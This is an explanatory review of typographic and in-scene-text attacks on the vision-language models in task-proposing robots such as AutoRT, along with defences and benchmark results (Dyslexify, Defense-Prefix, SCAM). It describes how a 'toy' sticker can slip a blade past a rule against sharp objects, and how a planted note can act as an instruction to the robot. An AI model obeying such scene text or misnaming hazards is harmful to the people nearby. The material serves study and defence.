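# Misleading text and images in a robot's surroundings, and their effect on the tasks it proposes

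## How a robot proposes tasks from what its cameras see

A robot that works in a home or office has to turn camera images into a record of its surroundings. Many robots now do this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and either scores how well they match or answers in words. In some robots, the model also suggests what to do with the things in view, without a person asking. Such a suggestion is a task proposal.

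These models respond to writing as well as to shape and colour. Rooms are full of writing, such as labels on jars and packaging, notes on a fridge, and signs on doors. Any writing that the robot's camera can see is called scene text. It can change the name a model gives to an object, and therefore the task the robot proposes. One of the simplest cases is a craft-knife blade with a sticker that reads "toy". The sticker doesn't change the blade, but the camera image now contains conflicting evidence about what the object is.

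### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, places images and phrases in one numerical space. Each image becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and so does each phrase. Training moves the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector v and a phrase's vector t:

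s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

To name an object, a program crops it from the camera image, scores it against every phrase on a prewritten list, and keeps the phrase with the highest score, even if that phrase is a poor match. If the scores are 0.21 for "sponge", 0.28 for "cup" and 0.19 for "apple", the robot records the object as a cup. A printed word can change the result, because an image of a word can score highly against the phrase for that word.

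An answering model takes an image with a question or request and replies in text. Its replies aren't limited to a fixed list, so it can name anything, count things or copy out a sign. It can also follow instructions it finds in its input, which a CLIP-style model cannot do because it outputs only a score.

A robot may use both CLIP-style models and answering models. CLIP-style models tend to handle searching and comparing, while answering models tend to provide descriptions, plans or verdicts. AutoRT, the best-documented system of this sort, uses both.

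### AutoRT, step by step

Robot-control models learn from recorded attempts at tasks, and someone has to think of those tasks. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses other models to propose them. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. Each robot had a wheeled base, one arm and a camera on its head, and one person typically supervised three to five robots.

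The robot first has to find somewhere to work. A detector picks out objects, a vision-language model turns each detection into a CLIP-style vector, and the robot stores the vector with a position from its depth sensor. These records form a semantic map of which objects are where. AutoRT's map stores vectors rather than names, so a search for "sponge" returns the place whose vector is nearest to the vector for that word.

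To choose destinations, the team averaged the text vectors of about seventy object names and took the dot product x of each stored vector with that average. They then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1:

score = (x − lowest x) / (highest x − lowest x)

The robot chose its destination at random, with probability proportional to this score. The seventy names include "poster", "slippery sign" and "yellow sign", so signs contributed to the average that influenced where the robots went. The team made the map once for each environment and copied it to every robot there.

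Next, with the robot in front of a table or counter, a question-answering model receives the camera image, describes the scene in text and names five objects. In one of the paper's examples, the five were soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge. The models that later propose and vet tasks do not receive the image. Ahn and colleagues list this text bottleneck among the system's limitations, and note that if the first model reports an object that is not there, the error can carry through every later step.

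A large language model, which handles text alone, then proposes tasks. Its prompt states that it is a robot in an office, sets out rules, and ends with material from the scene description. Before this step the system has already drawn an executor for the episode, and the prompt changes to suit:

- For a human who steers the arm remotely, the prompt calls for ten varied and dexterous tasks and rules out "boring pick and place".
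- For RT-2, a learned model that turns an image and an instruction into arm movements, it calls for ten tasks on set patterns, such as picking up one thing or moving it near another.
- For a scripted picking routine, it calls for three tasks, each made of the word "pick" and an object.

In 73,293 of the episodes, about 95%, the language model received only the names of a few objects in the room. These episodes used the scripted routine, whose prompt leaves out the description of the room.

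A language model still did better than pairing random verbs with objects from the list. Across 75 proposals in five scenes, 83% of its unguided tasks were feasible, compared with 52% of the random pairs, which included nonsense such as "open keyboard".

The team calls the rules in the prompt a Robot Constitution. Three adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, starting with a ban on injuring people. Three safety rules exclude tasks that involve living things, sharp objects "such as a knife", or electrical objects. Two more cover the robot's physical limits. It should not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt anything that needs two arms. The last rule has a slot for an operator's command, if there is one. Whether the rule on sharp objects applies depends on the words used for the object in the earlier step.

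The language model does not always follow the rules, so a second call to a language model filters the proposals. The prompt for this call repeats the rules, lists the executors and what each can do, and gives worked examples. For each task, the model returns either an executor or a reason to reject the task. Like the proposal step, the filter does not receive the image, and it does not receive the scene description either, so it can assess a task only by its wording. In the worked examples, "Pick person" is rejected under the rule against harm, and "pick up a shadow" is rejected because a shadow is not a real object. "Pick toy" is accepted and assigned to RT-2.

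Ahn and colleagues checked the filter on 259 proposals from 64 scenes. By their own labels, 31 of these were unsafe or infeasible and should have gone no further. The filter caught 17, or 55%, which raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%. All 14 misses were tasks meant for human operators, who refused them. (The team also tried the rules in scenes that it had deliberately stocked with hazards.)

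AutoRT then picks one task at random from those the filter has accepted for the chosen executor. How often a human took over depended on staffing. With one person to three robots, the system called on that person less than a third of the time. Humans completed 82% of their tasks, the scripted routine 21% and RT-2 4.7%. Most tasks given to the scripted routine or RT-2 therefore failed, and a bad proposal would often have failed too, simply because the robot was clumsy. After each attempt, a fine-tuned CLIP model scores how different the episode looks from earlier ones, and the cycle starts again.

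Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), the public announcement of AutoRT, says that good prompts and self-critique cannot guarantee safety. The robots also had safeguards that did not depend on the models. They stopped when the force on a joint passed a threshold, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Staff also removed unsafe objects from the rooms in advance. This was sensible, but it makes the 77,000 episodes weak evidence about what AutoRT would do in a room that still contained knives or other unsafe objects.

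### Systems that followed

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) treats AutoRT as an early example of what is now a line of work. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) describes a close successor, SOAR. In SOAR, a vision-language model identifies tasks that the current scene allows, and the system favours those the robot has tried least. The systems of 2026 differ mostly in how much freedom the model has.

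In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), one vision-language model receives an image of a table and writes an instruction directly, without a separate description step. A vision-language-action model, which like RT-2 turns images and an instruction into movements, carries out the instruction, and the system can run for up to eight hours without supervision. The example prompt in the paper encourages the first model to vary its nouns, for instance by writing "object" for "block", because odd wording produces more varied behaviour. The prompt contains no rule about sharp or otherwise dangerous things, and what the paper calls a safety filter limits the robot's joints and workspace.

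In *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model lists each object's name and shape before planning (a lemon, for example, is "oval"). The list then constrains the plan, which is meant to stop the robot from planning around objects that are not there. This check would miss a wrong name for an object that is there, unless the shape revealed the error.

*RoboClaw* (2026) also describes data collection in which the instruction to the robot's control model does not come directly from a human operator. *RoboGene* (2026) automates task proposals for a collection of 18,000 recorded robot movements.

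Other teams restrict the model to a list of tasks. *Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a robot for 26 hours on a fixed set of tasks. A program sampled a target task, favouring those with few successes so far, and a vision-language model worked out which tasks in the set would lead to it. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a task library, to keep instructions within what the control model can already attempt. A model that misreads the scene can still choose the wrong task from a list, but it cannot add a new one. *GUILD* (2026) goes further in its prompt for a simulated benchmark, which lists the available objects in text so that their names do not depend on a camera.

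People now supervise these robots less. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that AutoRT relied on human supervision to judge outcomes and reset the scene. In RADAR and Tether, a vision-language model judges success from images. Liang and colleagues needed five human interventions in their 26 hours, which took a minute in total. Someone who looks at the robot for only a minute a day is unlikely to notice a strange label.

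### Four kinds of misleading input

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and autonomous vehicles, sorts them by the assumption each one breaks: that the machine's goals reflect what its user wants, that its vision and language agree, or that its surroundings are as they seem. For task proposals, sorting attacks by what is in front of the camera is more useful.

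A false label is scene text that names an object as something it is not, such as the "toy" sticker on the blade in the household example. Researchers call it a typographic attack when somebody places a word in view to make a model misidentify what it sees. A false label can mislead both CLIP-style models and answering models, so it can affect a robot through either the semantic map or the scene description.

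An in-scene instruction is scene text that tells the robot what to do but did not come from its operator. An example is a sticky note on the kitchen counter that directs the robot to drop the car keys in the bin. The robot can identify the keys and the bin correctly and still make the mistake of treating the note as a command. This requires a model that can act on text, such as an answering model or a planner, the model that turns a command and a camera image into a list of robot actions. Ma and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of strict separation between a system's own instructions and whatever reaches it from the user or the environment. For example, one of AutoRT's rules requires the robot to obey orders from "human beings" without specifying which ones, so a note on a counter, presumably written by a person, could count as an order.

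A robot can also mistake a picture for the object it shows. If a cereal box has a life-sized banana printed on the front, the robot may list a banana and propose putting it in the fruit bowl. AutoRT's filter has an example that rejects shadows as unreal, but the example helps only when the task contains the word "shadow". If the scene description lists a banana, the filter receives a reasonable task about fruit.

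The remaining kind is a computed pattern: an image that an attacker calculates so that it disturbs the robot's movements without naming anything.

Misleading labels, instructions and pictures can all be in a room without anyone intending to deceive a robot. Someone may keep cleaning fluid in an old lemonade bottle that still has its label. A note that reads "please throw this out" may be from one flatmate to another. A cereal box may show a banana to help sell the cereal. The camera image can be the same whether or not the cue is deliberate, so a model has little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

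Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred, as each study defines it. In these trials somebody chose the word and where to put it, so the rate is evidence of what a determined person could achieve. It is not the chance that an ordinary kitchen will mislead a robot, which also depends on how often such labels occur and which way they face.

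Accidental cues are also more likely to fool people. An adult who picks up the blade will ignore the sticker because the blade is visible. No one can tell by looking what is in the lemonade bottle, so a person who has just come into the kitchen might pour a glass from it too.

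## Studies of model internals: why a written word counts as visual evidence

CLIP's image encoder, the half of the model that handles pictures, turns a craft-knife blade and its "toy" sticker into a single vector, and nothing in that vector marks which part came from writing. Since 2021, researchers have worked out much of how written words affect the vector, and several groups have tried to prevent that effect.

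### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Its training compares each image only with the captions in the same batch, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For*. If s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The sum runs over every caption in the batch, and the model learns τ along with its other parameters. The loss is small when an image's own caption scores well above the rest. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images in the same way.

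This formula does not distinguish a thing from its written name. If a photograph shows a bakery with the word "bakery" over the door, reading the sign is a good way to pick the right caption out of the batch. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) hypothesize that CLIP confuses the two because text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. They give example photographs but do not count how often this happens in CLIP's training data.

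The rule for naming an object has the same form. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write it as a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_i is the similarity score between the image and the i-th phrase on the list. In the released CLIP models, 1/τ is about 100, so the program multiplies each score by about 100 before taking the exponential.

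Some invented scores show what this does. Suppose the list holds only "knife" and "toy", and the bare blade scores 0.27 for "knife" and 0.22 for "toy". Then

p(knife) = e^27 / (e^27 + e^22) = 1 / (1 + e^−5) ≈ 0.993

or about 99% knife. Now somebody adds the sticker, and the scores become 0.25 for "knife" and 0.29 for "toy":

p(toy) = e^29 / (e^25 + e^29) = 1 / (1 + e^−4) ≈ 0.982

or about 98% toy. The score for "knife" has hardly moved, since the blade is still in the picture and the vector still reflects it. The word has simply added more to the other side. The 98% is also largely an effect of the scale: with a scale of 10 in place of 100, the same two scores would give 60% toy. A robot that asked a person for help only when its recogniser's confidence was low would not ask about this blade.

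A search of a semantic map like AutoRT's doesn't need the softmax, but the sticker would still move the blade up the ranking for "toy".

### How researchers found that CLIP reads

CLIP's training included no separate reading task. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. When the group found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested researching attacks that use written words.

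*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined individual neurons in CLIP, units that each produce a number in response to an image. The researchers collected the images that produced the highest numbers for each neuron and looked for what those images had in common. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By comparison, a face-detecting neuron in an older image classifier showed no significant response to drawings of faces or to text. The researchers called CLIP's neurons multimodal, after cells in the human brain that respond to both a person's photograph and their written name.

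If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on an image should push the model towards naming the thing. OpenAI's account of the work describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. When the group added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. When they put the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%, with weasel, remote control and hamster also ranked above meerkat. The group called these typographic attacks and found that photographs of handwritten words often worked too, so an attacker needed only pen and paper.

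These experiments showed that writing can activate the neurons, but not whether reading and seeing are separable inside the model. If they were the same process, any repair that removed one would damage the other. Materzyńska and colleagues investigated that question a year later.

Their first test left out CLIP's text encoder, the half that handles phrases. They used the image encoder to compare ordinary photographs with pictures of printed class names on a white background, and matched each photograph to the nearest picture of a word. The nearest word was correct for 10.6% of photographs on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and for 15.6% on a collection of 365 kinds of place. Chance is below 0.3% in both cases, so the encoder places a picture of the word "playground" closer to playgrounds than to most other scenes. The match is loose, though, as accuracy on the same ImageNet photographs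 was 56.7% with the text encoder.

In the second test, CLIP was given a picture of a random string of three to eight letters and had to pick that string out of 20,000. It succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real English words. Since the random strings have no meaning and CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of them, it must have some ability to recognise letters themselves, apart from linking familiar words to things.

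That suggested a way to take the spelling out. The team trained a matrix W that maps CLIP's 512-number vectors to 256 numbers, and compared images and phrases only after this step. Training used ImageNet photographs with random words laid over them, half of the words nonsense. It rewarded W for keeping a photograph close to its true class name in spite of the added word, and penalised it for preserving the match with the added word. A further term kept W close to orthogonal, meaning that it projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions without stretching them. (A companion matrix that kept the spelling and dropped the rest worked best with just 64 numbers.)

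On 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading written labels, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, although W was trained only on computer-added text. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 56.7% to 50.4% on ImageNet photographs without added text. When Azuma and Matsui later tried the method on ten datasets of ordinary pictures, average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 49.5%. With twelve more errors per hundred ordinary objects, a robot that rarely meets a misleading label would lose more than it gained.

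### Dyslexify: switching off the parts that carry words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where written words enter the final vector, rather than changing the vector itself. They worked with open versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one extra vector called the class token. Over many layers, the class token collects information from the patches, and at the end it becomes the image vector that CLIP compares with phrases.

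Attention heads gather information into the class token. In each layer, each head divides a total weight of one among the patches and the class token itself, then adds information from each to the class token in proportion to its weight. The smallest model the team studied has 144 heads and the largest has 576.

The team first looked for where in the network the word shows up, using a test set with a wrong class name laid over each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the added word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply and ended above 99% in every model. The increases came from the attention layers, while the layers between them tended to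 remove information.

Next came the search for the responsible heads. The team took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text at the bottom centre, so that they knew exactly which patches contained it. Each head then received a score:

T = sum over images of (attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches)

Most heads paid no special attention to that region. In the smallest model, a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the classifier for the added word began to succeed only after the layers containing these heads.

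A high score shows only where a head attends, so the team then tested the effect of switching heads off. Starting with the highest scorer, they set a head's contribution to the class token to zero and measured accuracy on the photographs with and without added words. If accuracy on the photographs with added words did not improve, they switched the head back on and tried the next. If it did improve, they kept the head off, provided that the total drop in accuracy on the photographs without added words was still less than one percentage point. They stopped when the total drop reached one point or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. The procedure requires no retraining.

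The team also tested cause and effect more directly by changing how the chosen heads divide their attention. When a head puts most of its weight on the class token itself, it takes in little information from the patches. Pushing the heads towards that state made the misleading word less effective, and pushing them away from it made the word more effective. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model appears to make this adjustment without intervention, drawing more on the patches when text is present. It also did so for some ordinary photographs, in which the team then found watermarks and copyright tags.

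The table gives results for the five model sizes as percentages. The reading column comes from a different test, in which the model sees a cropped photograph of a word and picks that word from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs, before → after | Photographs with a wrong word, before → after | Reading words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
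| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Switching off the chosen heads also raised accuracy on real photographs of objects with handwritten notes, by 9 to 31 points depending on the model and the set of photographs. On one set of skin images, added text cut the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the chosen heads brought it back to 81.4%.

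The clearest evidence so far about the mechanism is that at most a tenth of CLIP's attention heads carry much of a written word's influence into the image vector, and that object recognition barely depends on those heads.

After the repair, ViT-G was still about 14 points less accurate on photographs with a wrong word than on ordinary ones, and ViT-bigG about 6 points less accurate. Either some information about the word still reaches the vector by other routes, or the text hides part of the object. The repair also makes the models much worse at reading, so Hufe and colleagues advise against using them wherever reading is useful. They report that blurring any detected text before the image reaches CLIP gave better protection on the same test.

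They did not test attackers who adapt to the repair, on the grounds that no gradient (the mathematical signal that such attacks usually follow) leads from the model's output back to a choice of word. That rules out attacks that follow a gradient, but a person could still try several labels and keep whichever worked.

### Two earlier repairs

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, retrained CLIP and then partly undid the retraining. They first fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on scene photographs with wrong class names laid over them. Fine-tuning of this kind can spoil abilities that the model already had. So they mixed the old and new weights, the numbers that define the network:

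θ_patched = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_fine-tuned

Setting α to 0 keeps the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully retrained one. The team chose α by measuring accuracy on both the labelled photographs and ordinary ones. For a large CLIP model, accuracy rose by 41 points on 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached and fell by less than one point on ImageNet.

Azuma and Matsui changed the phrases without changing the network. Their Defense-Prefix is a learned vector that the program inserts before each class name, like a made-up word, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The new phrase is meant to match a real mouse as well as "a photo of a mouse" does, but to match the written word "mouse" less well. Training adjusts only this vector, to reduce both the error on photographs with a wrong word added and the difference between the model's answers on ordinary photographs with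 and without the prefix. The second quantity counts three times as much as the first. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 61.6% without the prefix and 60.9% with it, but dropped to 55.4% when training left out the second quantity.

Azuma and Matsui compared the repairs of the time on the same small CLIP model. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Wrong word added by computer | Real photographs with written labels |
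|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Projection (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| Weight interpolation (Ilharco and colleagues) | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui) | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

Weight interpolation gained 8 points on real photographs in Azuma and Matsui's tests, far less than the 41 that Ilharco and colleagues reported. Azuma and Matsui used a smaller model, different training photographs and a fixed α of 0.35. Model size probably explains part of the gap, because Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models are easier to mislead with a label and also easier to patch.

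Dyslexify came too late for that comparison, but Hufe and colleagues trained a Defense-Prefix for their ViT-L model and compared the two methods on three sets of real photographs. On the largest set, with 1,000 photographs, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the prefix by 7.8. On the 110 photographs from Ilharco and colleagues, the gains were 14.6 and 10.0. The prefix did better on the 180 from Materzyńska and colleagues, gaining 32.2 points to Dyslexify's 10.0. The results of both comparisons are good evidence that each repair helps, but weak evidence about which helps most, because the ranking depends on the photographs and each team was testing a method of its own.

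For a robot, the practical differences matter at least as much as the accuracy figures. Defense-Prefix doesn't change image vectors, so a robot with a semantic map of stored vectors could adopt it by changing only its search phrases. Weight interpolation and Dyslexify both change the image encoder, so the robot would have to recompute every stored vector from the original images. But with Defense-Prefix, the word "toy" is still present in the image vector, and it would affect any comparison that doesn't use a protected phrase, such as a search for objects that look like a given picture.

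Azuma and Matsui also tested Defense-Prefix in a setup close to the way robots use CLIP, where a detector first finds objects and a CLIP-style model then names each one. They added misleading text to every object in a standard set of photographs. When they supplied the correct outline of each object, the text lowered the detection score (out of 100) from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. When the system had to find the objects itself, the text lowered the score from 29.6 to 11.0, and the prefix recovered only 3.4 points. In that case, the prefix lost much of the benefit it had shown on neat photographs of single objects.

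No repair restores the model's accuracy to its level without a label, and newer encoders still need repair. *SCAM* (2025) found that handwritten labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across the models it tested. Some recent robot-control models have replaced CLIP with SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss but also maps images and phrases into a shared space. Iranmanesh and Liu report that SigLIP is vulnerable too, and they regard a full fix inside the encoder as an open problem.

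### Why the repairs don't carry over to models that answer in words

Robots usually rely on an answering model to describe the scene for task proposals, and the repairs fit such models poorly. Answering models such as LLaVA, an open model that joins a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model, use the patch vectors as well as the class token. Dyslexify stops certain heads from writing to the class token but leaves the patches untouched, so the word can still reach the language model through them. Hufe and colleagues point this out and call for further tests. Defense-Prefix needs a list of class names to modify, but an answering model composes its reply freely instead of choosing from such a list.

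Fine-tuning could in principle apply to any model, but someone would have to decide what to train for. CLIP can lose much of its reading ability and still name objects, which is all that many robots use it for. But people want a model that answers questions to be able to read. A household robot may have to tell salt from sugar in identical jars, find the right medicine, or notice that a bottle of milk is out of date. Training the model to ignore writing would stop it from mistaking a blade for a toy because of a sticker that reads "toy", but it would also make the model fail at these tasks. The model should instead report both that the object is a blade and that its sticker reads "toy". To do so, it has to keep the two facts separate, and removing its ability to read doesn't teach it that.

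*QuISE* (2026) adds evidence that models that answer questions about images are also misled because they read the text. The study took 600 pairs of a question and an image with misleading text, and altered only the region with the text. Some alterations kept the word but changed its look, by blurring, rotating or shrinking it or by changing its font or contrast. Others changed or removed the meaning, for instance by replacing "pen" with "object", or a word with meaningless characters. From the answers of two open models, the study concludes that the text misleads mainly through its meaning. Swapping one word for another should have made little difference if the text were only an odd patch that distracts the model.

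Current models do not always read the same text that a person in the room would. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place. At each letter position, thin sharp lines outline one letter and soft shading forms another. The team asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to transcribe everything written in the image, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the whole text, apart from capitals and spacing. None of the six was its maker's most capable model, but each was the latest version in its line at the time of the tests. Ten people did the same task.

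At 512 by 512 pixels, people read the outlined text in 99.7% of images and the shaded text in 96.3%. The models read the outlined text in 80.3% to 99.7% of images, depending on the model and the request, and the shaded text in at most 1%. Explaining in the request that there were two texts and how to look for the second made almost no difference.

When the team shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the thin outlines vanished, and the models could read the shaded text in 93.7% to 100% of cases. People scored 98.7%. The outlined text seems to keep the models from reading the shaded text when both are visible, although the team did not test either layer alone at full size. If the effect extends to real rooms, a robot could transcribe the same sign differently depending on its distance from it.

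The study used only English text in one style of lettering, and it tested transcription, so it doesn't directly measure how often a robot would misname an object. Overlaid lettering is also rare in a kitchen. The more useful result is that when the request mentioned two texts, the two Google models returned close to two per image, but the second was almost never correct. Sometimes it contained a few of the right letters and the rest were guesses. More often it was unrelated to the image. A safety check that relied on an answering model to list all the writing in view could therefore miss text that people can read, or be given text that isn't there.

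## Tests on photographs: how often a label changes the answer

A model that can read a label doesn't always name the object after it. To find out how often it does, researchers photograph objects with misleading words in view and count the answers that change. *SCAM* describes its collection as the largest and most varied set of such photographs with real handwriting.

### The same scene with and without the word

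Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with nine different phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. One shows a clock next to the word "taxi". The collection covers 660 kinds of object, including knives, axes and chainsaws, and the notes use 206 different words or short phrases. Hufe and colleagues tested Dyslexify on three older sets, none of which has more than 100 kinds of object.

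The team then made two altered copies of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they digitally replaced the writing with the same word in a standard typeface and the original ink colour. Everything else stays the same. If a model is right about the copy with the blank note and wrong about the original, the word caused the error. Labelled photographs alone can't establish that, because the model might have misnamed the object anyway.

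Every test had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. For a CLIP-style model, the list of phrases held only the object's name and the written word. An answering model was asked which of the two the image showed and had to reply with the letter of one option.

### Which CLIP-style models a note misleads

The team tested 99 CLIP-style models from OpenCLIP, a public software library. Compared with the blank notes, handwriting lowered their accuracy by 26 points on average, and the computer-added words lowered it by 36.

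The losses varied widely. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.0% to 32.0%, a loss of 66.9 points and the largest of the 99. A few models did slightly better with the word present, by up to 1.7 points. All of those had scored below 90% on the blank notes, and these weaker models had probably not learned to read well enough for a note to mislead them. Eight of the nine original OpenAI models scored below 50% on the handwritten notes, which means they chose the word on the note more often than the object.

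The average also depends on what happened to be in the library, which holds many versions of a few designs. Comparisons between similar models are more informative.

Accuracy on the handwritten notes depended heavily on training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across ten training sets for the same image encoder, ViT-B-16. The best model was trained on a pool of web images filtered by whether their captions overlapped with ImageNet class names. Another model, trained on images from the same pool that an OpenAI CLIP model had scored as good matches for their captions, reached only 71%. The OpenAI model itself reached 40%, and *SCAM* concludes that the filter passes on its weakness. This is plausible, because a model that responds to text in images will give a high score to a picture of a word whose caption repeats the word, so the filter will keep many examples that train the new model to respond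 to text too.

More data did not help either. The model trained on the "large" version of a collection called DataComp scored 80%, and the one trained on the "extra-large" version scored 68%. The second model was slightly better on the blank notes, so anyone choosing between them for a robot by ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that labels mislead more.

The effect of encoder type was less clear. SigLIP models averaged 75.8% accuracy on the handwritten notes, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models with the same training data. But there were only two models of each type, and nearly all of the difference comes from the larger pair, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP 61.4%. In the smaller pair, SigLIP scored 77.7% and CLIP 76.7%. The other SigLIP encoders in the test, trained on a different collection, scored between 81% and 90%, well above OpenAI's CLIP models.

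Encoders with smaller patches were usually easier to mislead, presumably because small patches make letters easier to read. Among encoders trained on the same data, one with patches 32 pixels wide scored 74.7%, while three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored 62% or 63%. The fourth, the biggest, scored 70.9%. Across all 99 models, *SCAM* found no noticeable link between a model's size and its loss of accuracy.

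Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the photograph. Robots that crop each object from the camera image before naming it may therefore be misled more often than in these tests, because a label on the object fills more of the cropped picture.

### Answering models and the size of the language model

Twelve answering models were tested on the same photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each, with two CLIP-style encoders at the top for comparison. A number followed by B in a model's name is the size of its language model in billions of parameters.

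| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Computer-added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
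| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder in the first row of the table. On its own, that encoder got only a third of the photographs with handwritten notes right, while LLaVA with the largest language model got 85% right. *SCAM* concludes that a larger language model can make up for a weak encoder.

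The evidence for this is suggestive but inconclusive. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Gemma did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion. Each improved only in its largest version. LLaVA's largest version is also built on a different family of language model, so size isn't the only difference. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion.

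To test whether the encoder was the main weakness, the team trained a small LLaVA model with a more robust one, but the new model lost about as much accuracy to the handwriting as the original. On its own, the new encoder had lost 25 points, compared with 65 for the usual one. The LLaVA model trained with it was correct on 89.7% of the blank notes and 45.5% of the handwritten ones, a drop of 44 points. The original fell 42 points, from 97.2% to 54.7%. The experiment covered only two encoders and one small language model, without any tuning, but it gives a designer little reason to expect that a robust encoder alone will make an answering model robust.

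The team also added a sentence to the question telling the model not to be fooled by typographic attacks, but the results barely changed.

### Handwriting and computer-added words

Researchers often add the misleading word by computer, because it is much quicker than writing notes and photographing them. *SCAM* compares the two methods directly. Among CLIP-style models that scored above 90% on the blank notes, the average model was misled by both versions of the word in 341 photographs, by neither in 648, by only the computer-added word in 154, and by only the handwritten one in 18. So the two versions had the same outcome about 85% of the time.

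*SCAM* concludes that computer-added words are a reliable substitute for handwritten notes. They are reliable for ranking models, but for CLIP-style models they exaggerate the loss from a handwritten note by about ten points. The difference was small for answering models, where handwriting led to a wrong answer in 28% of photographs on average and computer-added words in 26%. *SCAM* did not test printed labels, but packaging and printed signs have clean lettering, so they may harm a CLIP-style model more than the figures for handwriting suggest.

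### SceneTAP: words that fit the scene

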